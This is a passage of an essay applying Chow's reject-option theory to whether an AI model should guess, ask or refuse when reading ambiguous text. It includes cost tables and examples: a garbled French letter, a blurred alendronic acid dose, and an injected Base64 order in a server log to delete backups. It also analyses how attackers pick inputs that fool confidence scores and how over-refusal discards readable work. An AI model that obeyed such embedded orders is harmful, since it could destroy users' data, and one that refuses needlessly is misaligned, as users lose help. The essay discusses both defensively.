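Without asking, the model would pay min(R, (1 − p)W). Asking is the best choice when it costs less than that, which simplifies to

A < q × min(R, (1 − p)W)

Suppose that refusing costs 1, asking costs 0.2, and 90% of replies are useful. The table compares the three choices for a mistake that costs 4, such as a wrong word in a private letter, and one that costs 100, such as a wrong dose:

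| Cost of a wrong reading (W) | Chance of a right reading (p) | Guess | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.24 | ask |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.21 | guess |
| 100 | 0.97 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.30 | ask |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.21 | guess |

For W = 4, guessing beats refusing when p is above 0.75, and beats asking when p is above about 0.944. For W = 100, the two thresholds rise to 0.99 and about 0.998.

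With these values, refusing is never the best choice, because the loss from asking never exceeds 0.3. Refusing would be best only if guessing were too risky and asking weren't worthwhile, which here means that the chance of a useful reply is below 20%. An agent working overnight may well be in that position. The 0.2 penalty for a question also grows if the model keeps asking, since an archivist who has answered fifty questions will have less patience for the next one.

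Chow's 1970 paper also relates the error rate to the rejection rate, which helps explain why cautious systems annoy people. For an input exactly at the threshold between guessing and refusing, the chance of an error is R/W. Suppose a developer makes the model slightly stricter, so it refuses 100 more inputs from just above the threshold. If W = 4, this prevents about 25 wrong answers and loses 75 right ones. If W = 100, it prevents about one wrong answer and loses 99 right ones. That may be worthwhile for prescriptions, but nearly all the people the model refuses will have sent something it could read.

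### Why p is unreliable against an adversary

All of this depends on p. Chow assumed the designer knew how often each character occurred and how printing faults distorted it. Smudges on a cheque are accidents, so a designer with enough examples can work out how often a particular kind of mark was really a seven.

Estimates can be badly wrong even without an adversary. In another paper in Agrawala's collection, Donald Foley generated ten examples for each of two classes from the same random source, with 28 measurements per example. A straight line drawn through a plot of the results separated the two classes perfectly, but it would have done no better than chance on new examples.

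*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when p contains errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Its test used remote-sensing images, but the idea would suit languages too. If a model is more overconfident in reading Burmese than French, it could have a stricter threshold for Burmese. People who write in Burmese would then get more questions and refusals, so improving the estimate would be better.

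An adversary makes p wrong on purpose. Suppose a model is 99.9% confident in its reading of certain files, and that this figure is accurate for honest files. An attacker looks for the one file in a thousand that the model misreads, and can send it again and again. Taylor's attacker chose the four Korean characters in the same way.

If a fraction *a* of these files comes from such an attacker, the true chance of a correct reading is (1 − *a*) × 0.999. With W = 4, guessing beats refusing until attackers send about 25% of the files, but with W = 100, it does so only until they send 0.9%. A developer seldom knows this fraction, and attackers will send more such files once they find that the method works.

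Raising the confidence threshold is a weak defence because the attacker has chosen a file for which the confidence score is wrongly high. Hendrickx and colleagues note that rejecting inputs by confidence score depends heavily on the quality of that score. They also discuss rejecting inputs that are unlike anything in the training data, which can catch some deliberately misleading examples. But this would also reject the unusual files that archivists need help with.

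A cautious developer who can't trust p at all could assume it is zero. The expected harm from guessing is then W, so the model should refuse if W is greater than R and no reliable person can answer a question. This is the fail-safe default again, but only when a wrong reading does more harm than a refusal.

The developer can often change W. If the model only summarises a file, and the user can compare the summary with the original, a misreading may do less harm than a refusal, even if an attacker caused it. If the model deletes files based on what it has read, a misreading can do enormous harm. The possibility of an attack is therefore a better reason to restrict what a model does after reading a text than to stop it from reading.

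### Five possible responses

Between a silent guess and a flat refusal, a model has several options that reduce the cost of being wrong:

| Response | What the user gets | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and state the assumption | a translation with a note that the model read the file as KOI8-R | the user overlooks the note or can't judge it |
| Offer several readings | "fisherman or sinner" | the list omits the right reading or is too long to use |
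| Ask | a question now and an answer later | nobody replies, or the reply is wrong |
| Read but do not act | an account of what the text contains | the task requires action |
| Refuse | a statement that the model will not interpret the text | the model could have read it |

Stating the assumption helps because the user can catch a mistake. Suppose that an uncorrected wrong reading has a loss of W = 4, that the user notices 80% of wrong readings, and that correcting one has a loss of 0.2. The average loss from a wrong reading is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96. Since this is less than the loss from refusing, answering with a note is better than refusing at any value of p. The model should still ask when p is below about 0.77, but without the note it would have to ask whenever p was below 0.944.

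The same note helps much less when a mistake is dangerous. With W = 100, the average loss from a wrong reading is still about 20, and the threshold for answering rather than refusing falls only from 99% to about 95%.

Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a similar approach, "compromise recording", in which a system doesn't prevent a break-in but reliably shows that one has happened. Their example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, which the owner will notice. They say computer systems rarely use this approach because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the break-in. A model's note has the same weakness if it appears on page 40 of a translation, where the reader may not see it.

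Character recognition systems can also offer several readings. Ha (1997) describes "class-selective" rules, which rule out only the least likely characters for an ambiguous mark and count as correct if the true character remains. Keeping more candidates reduces the error rate but gives the reader more to choose from. A reader can easily compare two readings of "p�cheur", but a name in which every letter has become � has far too many possible readings to list.

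A refusal does not always prevent a wrong guess, because the user may then guess alone. Someone who needs to know what a letter says may try another program or guess at the damaged word. If they know less French than the model, their guess will be worse than the fairly good one the model would have made. R should include this harm, which a model that refuses can reduce by saying what it was unsure about.

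### A letter, a prescription and two files

Suppose someone asks for a translation of a French letter in which every é, è and ê has become �. A wrong word would do little harm, so W is about 4, and nobody has a motive to mislead the model. The model can restore "caf�" to "café" with almost no risk. In a sentence about nets and boats, "p�cheur" might have a 97% chance of meaning "fisherman", so guessing is again better than asking.

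If the word stands alone in a heading, each meaning may have a 50% chance of being right. The expected loss is then 2 for a guess, 1 for a refusal and 0.3 for a question. Printing both meanings might bring a loss of 0.05 in the reader's time and attention, which makes it the best choice. Refusing the whole letter would discard hundreds of clear words because of one doubtful one.

The model should ask the user for the original file, because the user may still have it and it would settle every doubtful word at once. If the letter has 60 doubtful words and asking one question carries a penalty of 0.2, the penalty is about 0.003 per word, which is less than the expected penalty for even a fairly safe guess.

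A blurred prescription is more dangerous. Alendronic acid, a drug for osteoporosis, comes in 10 mg tablets for daily use and 70 mg tablets for weekly use. Suppose a patient photographs a prescription for the drug, and the first digit of the dose could be a 1 or a 7. Both doses exist, so medical knowledge alone can't show which one was prescribed. A legible "once weekly" elsewhere on the page would make 70 far more likely, but a patient who took 70 mg every day would get seven times the intended amount.

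If W is 100 and the model is 97% sure of the digit, guessing has three times the average loss of refusing. The formula gives asking the patient an average loss of 0.3, but it assumes that a reply either settles the question or is plainly useless. Patients may confidently misremember their dose. If one reply in 50 is wrong in this way, the average loss from asking rises by 2, which makes asking worse than refusing.

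The model should read out the drug's name and everything else that is clear, explain that the dose could be 10 or 70 mg, and tell the patient to check with a pharmacist or the prescribing doctor, who can give a reliable answer, before taking any. Refusing the whole photograph would leave the patient to interpret the blurred number without a warning.

The third case is an agent that is looking for a fault in a server log and finds a Base64 string. The string decodes to an order to delete the server's backups. The reading is hardly in doubt, because Base64 decodes exactly. The agent doesn't know whether the user wants the backups deleted, but it would be just as uncertain if the order had been in plain English. Refusing to decode the string would hide a possible attack from the user and wouldn't help the agent find out what the user wants.

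The agent should decode the string, report it and leave the backups alone. Examining a log doesn't require permission to delete anything, so under the principle of least privilege the agent shouldn't have that permission. If a later task requires deletions, a sensible safeguard would be "separation of privilege", which Saltzer and Schroeder compare to a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys. The agent's decision could be one key and the user's confirmation the other. If nobody replies before morning, the agent can still finish analysing the log, since the analysis doesn't depend on the order.

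Suppose the user is asleep after telling the agent to run an installation script from a stranger's website, and the agent can't decode part of it. Reading the script without acting on it is no longer enough, because the task is to run it. The stranger may have written the script to do harm, and running it could destroy the user's files. The agent should fail closed and leave the script alone until the user wakes up.
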